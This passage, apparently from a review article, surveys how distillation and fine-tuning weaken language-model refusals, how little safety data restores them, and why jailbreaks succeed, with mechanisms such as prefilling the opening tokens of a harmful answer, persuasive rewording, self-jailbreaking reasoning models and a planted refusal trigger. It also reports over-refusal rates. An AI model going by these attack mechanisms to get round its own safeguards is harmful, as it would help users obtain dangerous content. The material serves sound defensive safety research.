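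The other students didn't follow this pattern. Under the same kind of attack, the students built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-14B changed little. The one built on Qwen2.5-32B resisted better than before, as did a later student built on Qwen3-8B. On SORRY-Bench, with a stronger version of the attack, the Qwen3-8B student's unsafe rate was 9.0%, compared with 16.1% for Qwen3-8B itself. When the attack text came at the start of the answer instead, the two rates were about equal, at 37.3% and 36.5%.

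These mixed results make sense if distillation pulls a student towards the behaviour in its training data, whatever its starting point. A base model refuses unreliably, so even a few refusals among R1's general examples could improve it. A well-aligned Llama model refuses more reliably to begin with, so its refusal rate can fall much further. The Qwen3-8B result fits less well, since Li and colleagues describe that starting model as instruction-tuned. Only one of a handful of students showed a strong decline, which is not enough to establish a rule.

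### Why a student seldom sees its teacher's refusals

The number of refusals that reach a student is easy to estimate. If a developer sends N prompts, a share h of them harmful, the teacher refuses a share r of those, and the developer's quality filter keeps a share k of the refusals, then the training data contains about

N × h × r × k

refusals. Suppose that a developer collects 100,000 answers, 0.1% of the prompts are harmful, the teacher refuses 90% of these, and the filter removes nine out of ten refusals because they look like failed answers. Only 9 refusals remain.

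The resulting data trains the student to answer every time. As with refusal data, the effect spreads to similar prompts, so a student that always answers ordinary questions about medicines becomes somewhat more likely to answer dangerous ones.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested an extreme case. They sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers. They used LoRA, a low-cost method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The whole process cost about $12. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to Meditron, the newly trained Llama and the Llama model from before this training, and an automatic judge labelled the answers.

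The student gave unsafe answers to 43 of the 50 requests (86%), the teacher to 33 (66%) and the untrained model to 23 (46%). The sample is small, but the models answered the same requests, which makes the comparison more sensitive. The verdicts for the student and the untrained model differed on 22 requests. Given the totals, the student must have given the unsafe answer on 21 of these and the untrained model on one. On a set of 5,000 machine-written requests, the gap was smaller but still clear, with unsafe rates of 65% for the student, 49% for the teacher and 48% for the untrained model.

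Training on harmless answers alone therefore made the model less safe. The study is weaker evidence of how a good teacher's refusals get lost, because its teacher gave unsafe answers to 66% of the requests. That figure is also hard to reconcile with the study's report that the teacher gave substantive answers to only 14%. The student didn't copy its teacher very well either. By one measure of similarity in meaning, its answers were less like the teacher's (0.42) than the untrained model's were (0.50). Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transfers while safety doesn't, but the evidence for the loss of safety is much stronger than the evidence for the transfer of skill.

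*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (September 2026) is closer to a typical developer's situation because its student models were already aligned. It also found that distillation on harmless tasks made these models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that the prompt template used in training could make this worse.

### When the student does see refusals

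The obvious remedy is to include harmful prompts, so that the teacher's refusals enter the data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three small assistants on its answers. They then tested the students on 3,150 harmful prompts from a different collection, including some in languages that the training had not covered, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

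All three students did worse in the main run. In a further experiment, the researchers kept only o1-mini's simple refusals. The table shows the share of unsafe answers in each experiment.

| Student | Before training | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

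Repeated runs confirmed the declines in Gemma and Qwen, but the small change in Llama was not statistically significant. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA still produced an unsafe rate of 19.8%, so low-cost training wasn't the reason for its decline. Larger students of up to 14 billion parameters also got worse.

The problem seems to come from o1-mini's answers. An automatic classifier labeled 57% of them simple refusals and 33% borderline, such as careful discussions of sensitive history or of an unsafe role-play. The borderline answers are acceptable from o1-mini, which can keep them within safe limits, but a small student model may learn mainly to give long, helpful replies to such prompts. When the borderline answers were left out, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before training, and Gemma lost less of its safety.

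Removing those answers also made the training set smaller, so some of the improvement could come from less training rather than better data. Zhang and colleagues would need a control trained on the same number of randomly chosen answers to rule this out. All three students also got worse at school maths, whichever set they learned from. Llama's score on one benchmark fell from 70% to about 62%.

Distilling from a safe model is not a reliable safety measure on its own. Refusals copied from the teacher can help, but a developer has to check the teacher's outputs and then test the student.

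### Can refusals pass through harmless data?

Distillation can sometimes pass on traits that never appear openly in the training examples, so a student might pick up its teacher's refusals from harmless answers alone. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teachers to refuse any prompt containing a certain trigger and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of these prompts. The researchers then trained students on the teachers' responses to ordinary instructions, with no examples of the triggered refusal.

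The researchers distilled the teacher in two ways. In sequence distillation, the student sees only the text that the teacher wrote. In logit-based distillation, it learns to match the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. These probabilities include any small chance of refusing, which the text alone doesn't show.

Students trained on text alone refused about 1% of the triggered prompts on average, hardly more than before training. Those trained with the probabilities refused 57.5% on average, and 85.5% in the best case. Knowledge, however, transferred with either method. When the researchers also trained teachers on benchmark questions, those teachers' students improved from about 26% to 31% on a hard science benchmark.

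Planted triggers and safety alignment both show up only on certain prompts. If those prompts are missing from the distillation data, the teacher's text looks the same with or without the trigger rule. Knowledge probably affects a wider range of answers, so more of it passes to the student. The comparison is limited because a planted trigger is an arbitrary rule with one fixed refusal sentence, while real refusals depend on a broad sense of what is harmful.

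A developer who distils from a closed commercial model usually gets its text but not its full probabilities, so it has to train on text, the method that passed on almost no refusals. Access to the probabilities might not solve the problem, since Zhang and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which logit-based distillation damaged safety even more than training on text did.

### Anthropic's claim about distilled models

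These experiments are relevant to a public dispute. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly collecting answers from its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The announcement states that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards", then says more cautiously that such models are unlikely to retain them.

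The cautious version fits the evidence well. According to Anthropic, the companies wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Prompts on these subjects rarely call for a refusal, so h would be close to zero and Claude's safeguards would mostly not transfer. A company that legitimately distils its own model with the same prompts should expect the same result.

It doesn't follow that the resulting models have no safeguards. A developer that doesn't get Claude's refusals through distillation can still add its own, and Anthropic reports no safety tests of these models. In other tests, DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 Pro refused nearly all plain harmful requests, which shows that at least one of the three companies trains its models to refuse. Both models were weak under attack, so it would be more accurate to say that their safeguards break easily than that they have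 none. But nobody outside the companies knows how much any particular model learned from Claude, and the weakness could have another cause.

Anthropic also describes an example of distillation used to teach avoidance. It says that DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably so that DeepSeek's own models would learn to steer away from censored topics. If so, a developer that wants a student model to avoid certain subjects can get the training data from a teacher model, but the developer has to ask for it.

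Anthropic sells access to the models it accuses others of copying, and it uses the episode to argue for tighter export controls on chips. Both are reasons to want independent evidence for the claim about safeguards, and the announcement doesn't provide any.

### Erosion or cost?

The evidence that further training erodes refusals is strongest where developers took an assistant that already refused harmful requests and trained it on harmless material. They did this with s1.1-7B, the Llama student of R1 and the aligned students in the template study. The clearest case is s1.1-7B, where 1,000 examples were enough to erode its refusals. The last rounds of R1's own training started from a base model with few reliable refusals to erode, so the evidence suggests weak safety training and perhaps an effect of reasoning instead.

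None of the studies varied the budget while keeping the data the same, so they can't rule out a separate effect of cost, but their evidence gives it little support. Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in reasoning models from Microsoft and Nvidia, which could have afforded refusal data. In the medical study, the number of unsafe answers rose from 38 to 43 out of 50 when the training examples doubled from 5,000 to 10,000. The increase could be due to chance, but the result doesn't suggest that more of the same training would have helped.

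Cheap recipes are still more exposed to this kind of damage, because distillation and training on checkable answers do nothing to preserve the original model's refusals. A developer with little money may also skip the tests that would reveal the loss. But preventing it need not be expensive. Yong and Bach added as few as 50 safety examples to the 1,000 problems used to train s1.1-7B, and the retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability.

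## How much refusal data a small budget needs

Fifty safety examples were enough for s1.1-7B, but published figures range from a single example to a thousand or more. They vary partly because a model that once refused harmful requests is easier to train than one that never did. The goal also matters, because a model needs very little data to learn to refuse but more to learn to refuse only harmful requests.

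### Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, made an early estimate using the Alpaca recipe. They added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 of Alpaca's instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures. The harmful prompts started as questions that hired workers wrote to provoke another model. GPT-3.5-turbo turned them into instructions and wrote safe answers, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed by hand.

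Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. General ability barely changed. With 2,000 safety examples, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 77.1% on a reading test and from 79.7% to 79.3% on a test of physical common sense. The researchers tested only direct requests and expected that skilled attackers could still jailbreak the models.

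The main side effect was over-refusal. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B was too cautious with more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Models whose safety examples were phrased as questions ("How do I...?") were more likely to carry out harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") than models whose examples were phrased as instructions or as an even mix of the two.

Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe on newer base models, with 1,000 refusals and 20,000 ordinary examples. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B then refused over 90% of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B refused about 75%. The models also refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and both refusal rates rose as training went on.

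### Mixing safety data in or adding it afterwards

Mixing refusal data into fine-tuning doesn't require a new training method. If every example counts equally, the loss over the combined data is

L = (1 − s) × L_general + s × L_safe

where L_general and L_safe are the average losses on the ordinary and the safety examples, and s is the share of safety examples. For 500 to 1,000 safety examples among 20,000 others, s is about 2.4% to 4.8%. Some training software averages over tokens instead, which gives short refusals less weight. Suppose that a developer mixes 50 safety examples of 500 tokens with 1,000 maths solutions of 5,000 tokens. The safety examples make up 4.8% of the examples but only 0.5% of the tokens. A developer can correct for this by giving the safety data its own weight in the loss. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses such a weight,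 separately from the choice of examples.

The alternative is to finish the capability training and then train on safety data alone. Nothing in that last stage rewards the model for keeping its other skills, which seems to matter for reasoning models. Yong and Bach mixed their safety examples into the original training data, and s1.1-7B kept its reasoning ability. Xie, Huang and colleagues instead trained the finished s1.1-7B on about 1,000 safety examples (*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). The model's average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the safety dataset.

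The two studies used different training settings and tests, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, mixing plausibly harms reasoning less, because the maths examples keep correcting any drift away from good reasoning. Mixing requires repeating the capability training, which may be too expensive, or impossible for someone who only has the finished model. A reasonable compromise is to include some capability examples in the later safety stage.

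### Reasoning models: 50, 10 and 30 examples

Yong and Bach took their 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 in which the answer comes after reasoning about a safety policy. On the plain StrongREJECT requests, the attack success rate was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% without the safety data. Three known types of jailbreak that the safety examples didn't cover succeeded 14% to 17% of the time, compared with 85% to 92% without the safety data. On WildJailbreak, a more varied collection of jailbreaks, the rate fell from 90.7% to 19.7%.

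A Llama model trained the same way had rates of 8.1% on plain requests and 24.6% on WildJailbreak. Training on all of STAR-1 gave 7.8% and 21.4%, so twenty times as much data of the same kind added little resistance.

Xie and colleagues added as few as ten safety examples after the reasoning training. They drew ten from each of three safety datasets and compared the results with those from training on the full dataset. The table shows the share of safe answers to the plain StrongREJECT requests and to 250 WildJailbreak prompts, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model did not refuse. The model without safety training does better here than in Yong and Bach's test partly because the judge is different.

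| Safety data added to s1.1-7B | Examples | Safe, plain requests | Safe, jailbreaks | No over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.0% | 48.8% | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 87.9% | 85.6% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.1% | 98.4% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 95.6% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 75.4% | 96.8% | 43.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.1% | 100.0% | 81.2% |

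Training on ten examples restored most of the refusals, but the models also refused about half or more of the harmless prompts, so the safety scores overstate how well ten examples work. The scores also depend on the test. On another set of 1,000 harmful requests, scored by a different judge, the model trained on all of R1-ACT still gave harmful answers 40.0% of the time.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* describes restoring safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small open-weight reasoning model, with only 30 prompts, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. The researchers gave the model no example refusals to train on. In each of 300 rounds, they made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights and had each copy answer ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, and the researchers moved the weights towards the copies that scored best. They also pulled the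 weights back towards their starting values to protect the model's other skills.

The repair lowered VibeThinker's unsafe rate on 200 new harmful requests, sent plainly, from 15.4% to 9.9%. Qwen2.5-3B, which VibeThinker was built on, scored 10.5%. Accuracy on 200 maths problems went from 93.0% to 92.5%. The researchers also reworded or encoded harmful requests in 20 ways. The most effective way got the repaired model to comply 23.4% of the time. The figure for the most effective one against the original model was 58.8%, though the settings of the two tests may not match exactly. The same judge scored both the training and the main test, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. The researchers say they still need a proper test of over-refusal.

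The method used only 30 prompts, but it needed 90,000 scored answers. Thirty prompts may also not be enough for other kinds of reinforcement learning. When the researchers tried the group-based method that DeepSeek used for R1, 30 prompts gave an unsafe rate of 21.3%, worse than before training, and 1,000 prompts gave 15.2%, about the same as before. If all eight answers to a prompt are good refusals, they get the same score, so every A in the earlier formula is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With only 30 prompts, the model soon runs out of ones whose answers get different scores.

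### Why so few examples can be enough

Xie and colleagues suggest that safety training in these models mostly activates knowledge they already have. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 94.6% of the StrongREJECT requests safely before reasoning training turned it into s1.1-7B. Yong and Bach found that s1.1-7B could still recognise harm. If Xie and colleagues are right, a few examples only have to teach the model to refuse again when it recognises harm, because it already knows what harm is and how to refuse.

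The best evidence on how much refusal data is needed comes from *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which took models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks, weakening their refusals. It then trained each model on one short refusal, repeated ten times. Mistral 7B originally answered 23.6% of 330 plain harmful requests. This rose to 29.4% after fine-tuning on school maths, then fell to 16.4% after training on the single refusal. For Qwen2.5 7B, the corresponding rates were 12.1%, 14.5% and 9.1%.

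Each model ended up somewhat below its original rate, and the one that started less safe remained less safe. The final rates were almost the same after training on harmful answers, which had pushed both models above 95%. We would expect this if the example revived refusal behaviour the models had already learned, whereas teaching refusal from scratch would give them no obvious reason to return to their old levels. But the researchers used an optimisation method to choose the example from 256 candidates, so a random refusal might work less well. They also didn't measure over-refusal.

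The explanation is also incomplete, because after training on ten STAR-1 examples, s1.1-7B gave safe answers to 98.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 56.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it came from. It also refused much more often than that model, including many harmless requests. A few examples may revive a general tendency to refuse without restoring the original model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

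A base model has no safety training to revive, so it probably needs more refusal data. The results for LLaMA, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 suggest several hundred to a thousand examples, and even after a thousand, the smallest Qwen model still answered about a quarter of harmful prompts. However, the base models may have needed more examples partly because there was more ordinary data to outweigh, since 1,000 safety examples among 20,000 others is the same share as 50 among 1,000. None of these studies trained a base model and its aligned version on identical mixtures, which would separate the two explanations. Until one does, a developer starting from a base model would be safer planning for hundreds of examples.

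### What the training costs

Fine-tuning takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training data, two to run the model forwards and four to work out how to change the weights. For 1,000 safety examples of 1,000 tokens, three passes through the data and a model with 7 billion parameters, the total is

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1,000 × 1,000 × 3) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

A modern data-centre GPU can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Training would then take a little over five minutes and cost about $0.18 at $2 per GPU-hour.

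Measured training times are longer than the formula predicts, but the cost is still low. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 safety examples with five passes through the data. This took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, or about $2.70 to $3.90 at the same price. The formula gives about $1.30 for examples of 1,000 tokens, so real training may cost two or three times the estimate. Even then, the 7-billion-parameter run would cost less than $1. Updating all of such a model's weights may need more memory than one GPU has, but LoRA and similar methods avoid this.

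Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to write its answers. The 1,000-prompt run on VibeThinker needed only about 3.5 times as many operations as the example above, but it occupied eight GPUs for 5.7 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $91, excluding the fees for Claude's scoring, which the researchers don't report.

People's time is likely to cost far more than the fine-tuning. Checking 1,000 examples at three minutes each takes 50 hours, or $1,500 at $30 an hour. Specialised subjects cost more. The medical study, for example, relied on clinicians to validate its trusted safety examples.

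Adversarial testing is another large expense. Testing 400 requests with ten attacks and 20 attempts per attack produces 80,000 answers. An automatic judge has to score all of them, and a human has to judge some. The developer also has to repeat at least part of the test whenever the training data changes.

The cost of lost capability is harder to estimate. Safety training can undo the reasoning training, in which case the developer has wasted the money spent on both.

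### The safety tax

Huang and colleagues introduced the name "safety tax" for the reasoning ability that a model loses through safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it formally. If J is the model's reasoning performance, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards, then

tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B, a larger relative of s1.1-7B, on 1,000 examples from one of two safety datasets after its reasoning training. Each DirectRefusal example contains a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long reasoning written by another model. The table shows average accuracy on three reasoning tests and the share of harmful answers to 1,000 plain requests, without jailbreaks.

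| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. One of the three tests has only 30 problems, but accuracy also fell from 91.6% to 48.8% on a set of 500 maths problems. Training on SafeChain reduced reasoning ability much less, but it also improved safety less. A third model, LIMO 32B, lost eight points on a science test after training on SafeChain and became no safer.

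More refusal data can reduce reasoning accuracy further. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy in s1.1-7B fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They think this happens because the safety examples, written by people or other models, don't match the way the model itself writes. To reduce the mismatch, they had s1.1-7B restate the examples in its own words before training it on them. With the full DirectRefusal set, restating the examples raised average reasoning accuracy from 18.5% to 48.7% and lowered the average safety score from 99.5% to 96.3%.

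The cheapest version of this experiment had the best result. The researchers trained s1.1-7B on the restated examples with a low-memory form of LoRA on a single GPU, and it scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above the original model's 57.8%, and 98.7% on safety. Training on the original examples with the same method left the scores on all three safety tests unchanged, which suggests that it barely changed the weights. Researchers could easily mistake such a result for evidence that a model needs more data.

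Safety training doesn't have to weaken a model's other skills, since the safety data in Tülu 3 barely affected them. Tülu 3 mixed its safety data with its other training data and did not train the model to reason at length, and both choices may have helped.

### Limiting over-refusal

Over-refusal depends on the content of the safety data as well as the amount. R1-ACT is the clearest example in Xie and colleagues' study. The full dataset includes harmless requests and teaches the model to assess each request before answering. The model trained on it over-refused on 19% of XSTest, compared with 56% for the model trained on a ten-example sample that happened to contain only harmful requests.

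Some recent recipes therefore use more borderline requests than harmful ones. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses five sensitive requests for every two harmful ones, in a set of about 3,500 examples. The form of the training answers also affects over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, models trained only on reasons for declining over-refused less than models trained on refusal statements, whether or not those included reasons. This held for every amount of safety data from 256 to 2,048 examples.

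Adding more safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning three chat models on school maths. With one safety dataset, a small share greatly reduced the attack success rate, but a larger share sometimes raised it again, perhaps because the model overfitted to the kinds of harm in the examples. Where safety improved, over-refusal generally increased too.

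### Choosing the amount

Since the training itself is so cheap, a developer can try several amounts rather than rely on a published figure:

1. Test both the starting model and the current one on plain harmful requests, harmless lookalikes and the skills that matter most. If the current model refuses less than the starting one did, begin with about 50 safety examples. If the starting model never refused reliably, begin with about 500.
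2. Collect more examples than needed, with at least as many harmless lookalikes as harmful requests. Word them as both questions and instructions, and keep test prompts out.
3. Have the model restate the target answers in its own words, and check the results by hand.
4. Set limits before training. For example, the developer might allow 5% unsafe answers, 10% over-refusal and a two-point loss in reasoning.
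5. Train versions with increasing amounts, such as 50, 150, 500 and 1,000, mixed with the capability data where possible. Repeat each with different random samples, because the choice of examples matters a great deal when there are few of them.
6. Take the smallest amount that meets all the limits. If none does, check that the training changed the model at all, then change the examples before adding more of them.
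7. Test the chosen version with jailbreaks. If it refuses plain requests but gives way under attack, it probably needs a different kind of safety data, since the full STAR-1 set resisted jailbreaks only slightly better than 50 examples from it.

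## Training refusals that hold under attack

Refusal data usually teaches a model to decline plain harmful requests, but is often less effective at teaching it to resist jailbreaks. In Huawei's tests, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 gave unsafe responses to fewer than 2% of plain requests but to more than half under attack. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several explanations for this gap, most of which concern the content of the safety examples more than their number.

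### Competing goals and gaps in coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually agree, but an attacker can make them compete by wording a request so that refusing would break an instruction or produce unlikely text. The model then refuses only if its safety training outweighs what it learned from pretraining and instruction data.

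Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. The model can therefore understand unusual forms of request that had no refusal examples in safety training. Learned refusals generalise mainly to requests similar to the training examples, so they barely extend to these unusual forms.

Wei and colleagues built attacks around these two ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which their developers had trained extensively for safety. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 based on the developers' adversarial tests. Those models are now out of date, so the rates don't describe current ones, but the explanations have held up better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence that safety training fails on inputs outside the range it covered.

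Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem. Scale doesn't remove the conflict between goals, and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that safety training has to cover. This fits the later finding that size did not predict resistance. Their suggestion that jailbreaks may be inherent to this kind of training looks less certain now, since GPT-5.2's unsafe rate stayed at 0.2% under attack in Huawei's test, though that test used only one attack and targeted a complete service.

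### Refusals a few words deep

A more specific weakness came to light a year later. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared aligned models with their base models on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At each position k in the answer, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure that Kini and colleagues later applied to whole answers:

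D(k) = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) × log [π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<k₎)]

Here x is the request, y₍<k₎ is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts to help. If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 98% and 2%, and the base model 30% and 70%, the divergence is about 1.09. If, further into the answer, the probabilities are 52% and 48% for one model and 50% each for the other, the divergence is 0.0008.

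For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence between the aligned and base models was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would.

Changing the first few words of a model's answers can make it look safe, because a refusal tends to continue once it has begun. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1% without any further training. Safety training can therefore succeed on plain requests just by making such openings likely.

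The weakness shows in the probability of a harmful answer h, which is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token)

If safety training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0.1% but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 90%, the probability of the whole answer is 0.09%. But if an attack gets the model past the first token, the probability is 90%.

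Ordinary training teaches a model little about refusing beyond the opening words. People who write example answers don't start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad start, so it gets almost no practice recovering from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. After a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts most of what follows, so the gradients (which determine how training changes the weights) are small for those later tokens, and nearly all the learning takes place in the opening ones.

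### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this with what they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. Training minimises

−log π(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)

so the model learns to refuse after a bad start, but not to write the bad start itself. In half of the cases k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with ordinary instructions and the model's own original answers to them. The table shows attack success rates on the same 330 requests.

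| Type of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many answers with varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model improved most against the attacks that the new examples resemble. The success rate of attacks that used optimised text only halved, which suggests that deeper refusals don't remove the need for broad coverage. The model became slightly less useful, as its win rate against an older assistant fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

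Shallow refusals may also explain why harmless fine-tuning erodes them so easily, since a small shift in the opening tokens is enough. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that holds those tokens in place:

L = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log [π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this multiplies the training signal at position t by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes the token likelier than the aligned model did. If the token has become 2.7 times as likely, the weight is 0.24 for β = 2 and 0.95 for β = 0.1. They used 2 for the second to fifth tokens, 0.5 for the first, and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could still learn the task.

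Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama 2 7B Chat's harmful rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the new loss raised it to only 3.2%. The summaries were almost as good, scoring 50.1 with the new loss and 51.7 without it. On school maths, the new loss lowered accuracy by about four points, and ordinary fine-tuning had done little damage to safety anyway. The method suits developers who start from an aligned assistant, because it needs no safety data. It may suit reasoning models less well, because their first tokens open a chain of thought and the excuses that led s1.1-7B to comply could come much later.

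Later studies differ on how far into an answer a refusal's effect needs to extend. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divided preference training into stages, which made harmful text less likely throughout the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the effect was 2.7 times as large as with standard training, and the models were better at resisting attacks on the start of the answer. *SAVeR²*, which trains safety reasoning with checkable rewards, also produces high divergence throughout responses to harmful requests and low divergence on general prompts.

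*ShallowDefend* (2026), by contrast, keeps the change near the beginning of the response. Its model writes an assessment of the request and a decision before answering. The divergence peaks around the decision and then fades, so the refusal no longer depends on a stock opening phrase. Either approach could work, and the divergence alone can't show which is safer because it measures where training changed the model rather than whether the change stops harmful answers.

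Models often seem to have the information they need to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal activations distinguished harmful answers more clearly as the answers got longer. The signal was strong mainly at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, which the study inserted partway through an answer. As with s1.1-7B, detecting harm was not enough to make the model refuse.

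### Three safety datasets on the same model

If coverage and depth matter, two datasets of the same size could give very different results. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student, each trained on different safety data. One used STAR-1, the 1,000 examples from which Yong and Bach took their 50. Another used the 15,000 examples in RealSafe-R1. For the third, Zhang and colleagues made their own 1,000 examples with improved reasoning.

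They sent 50 harmful requests plainly, then reworded them persuasively, then used a stronger attack in which another model revises each request based on the answers. The table shows attack success rates, over-refusal on 150 harmless XSTest prompts, and average accuracy on three reasoning tests.

| Safety data | Examples | Plain requests | Persuasive rewording | Stronger attack | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
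|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% | 64% | 66% | 0.8% | 58.4% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 42% | 34.0% | 58.9% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 15,000 | 0% | 2% | 8% | 36.0% | 58.3% |
| Improved reasoning | 1,000 | 4% | 4% | 12% | 6.7% | 58.9% |

With 32-billion-parameter models, the stronger attack succeeded 46% of the time after training on STAR-1, 12% after RealSafe-R1 and 8% after the improved data. The difference between 8% and 12% is only four requests versus six, so the improved data did about as well as RealSafe-R1, a set 15 times its size. A test of plain requests alone would have ranked STAR-1 level with RealSafe-R1 and ahead of the improved data.

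The comparison is not entirely even. Zhang and colleagues built their harmful examples by combining 200 questions with 20 known jailbreak templates, so their model was trained on disguised requests. They also trained it on 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, the benchmark they used to measure over-refusal. The test prompts were different but of the same type.

In their other experiments, leaving out the 100 harmless prompts raised over-refusal in the 7-billion-parameter models to as much as 54.7% and lowered average attack success to 2% or less. They also trained a model on the harmless prompts and on answers to their own requests, generated with RealSafe-R1's instructions. This model over-refused 5.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the released RealSafe-R1 model. Most of the advantage in over-refusal therefore probably comes from the harmless prompts and the choice of requests, not from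 better reasoning.

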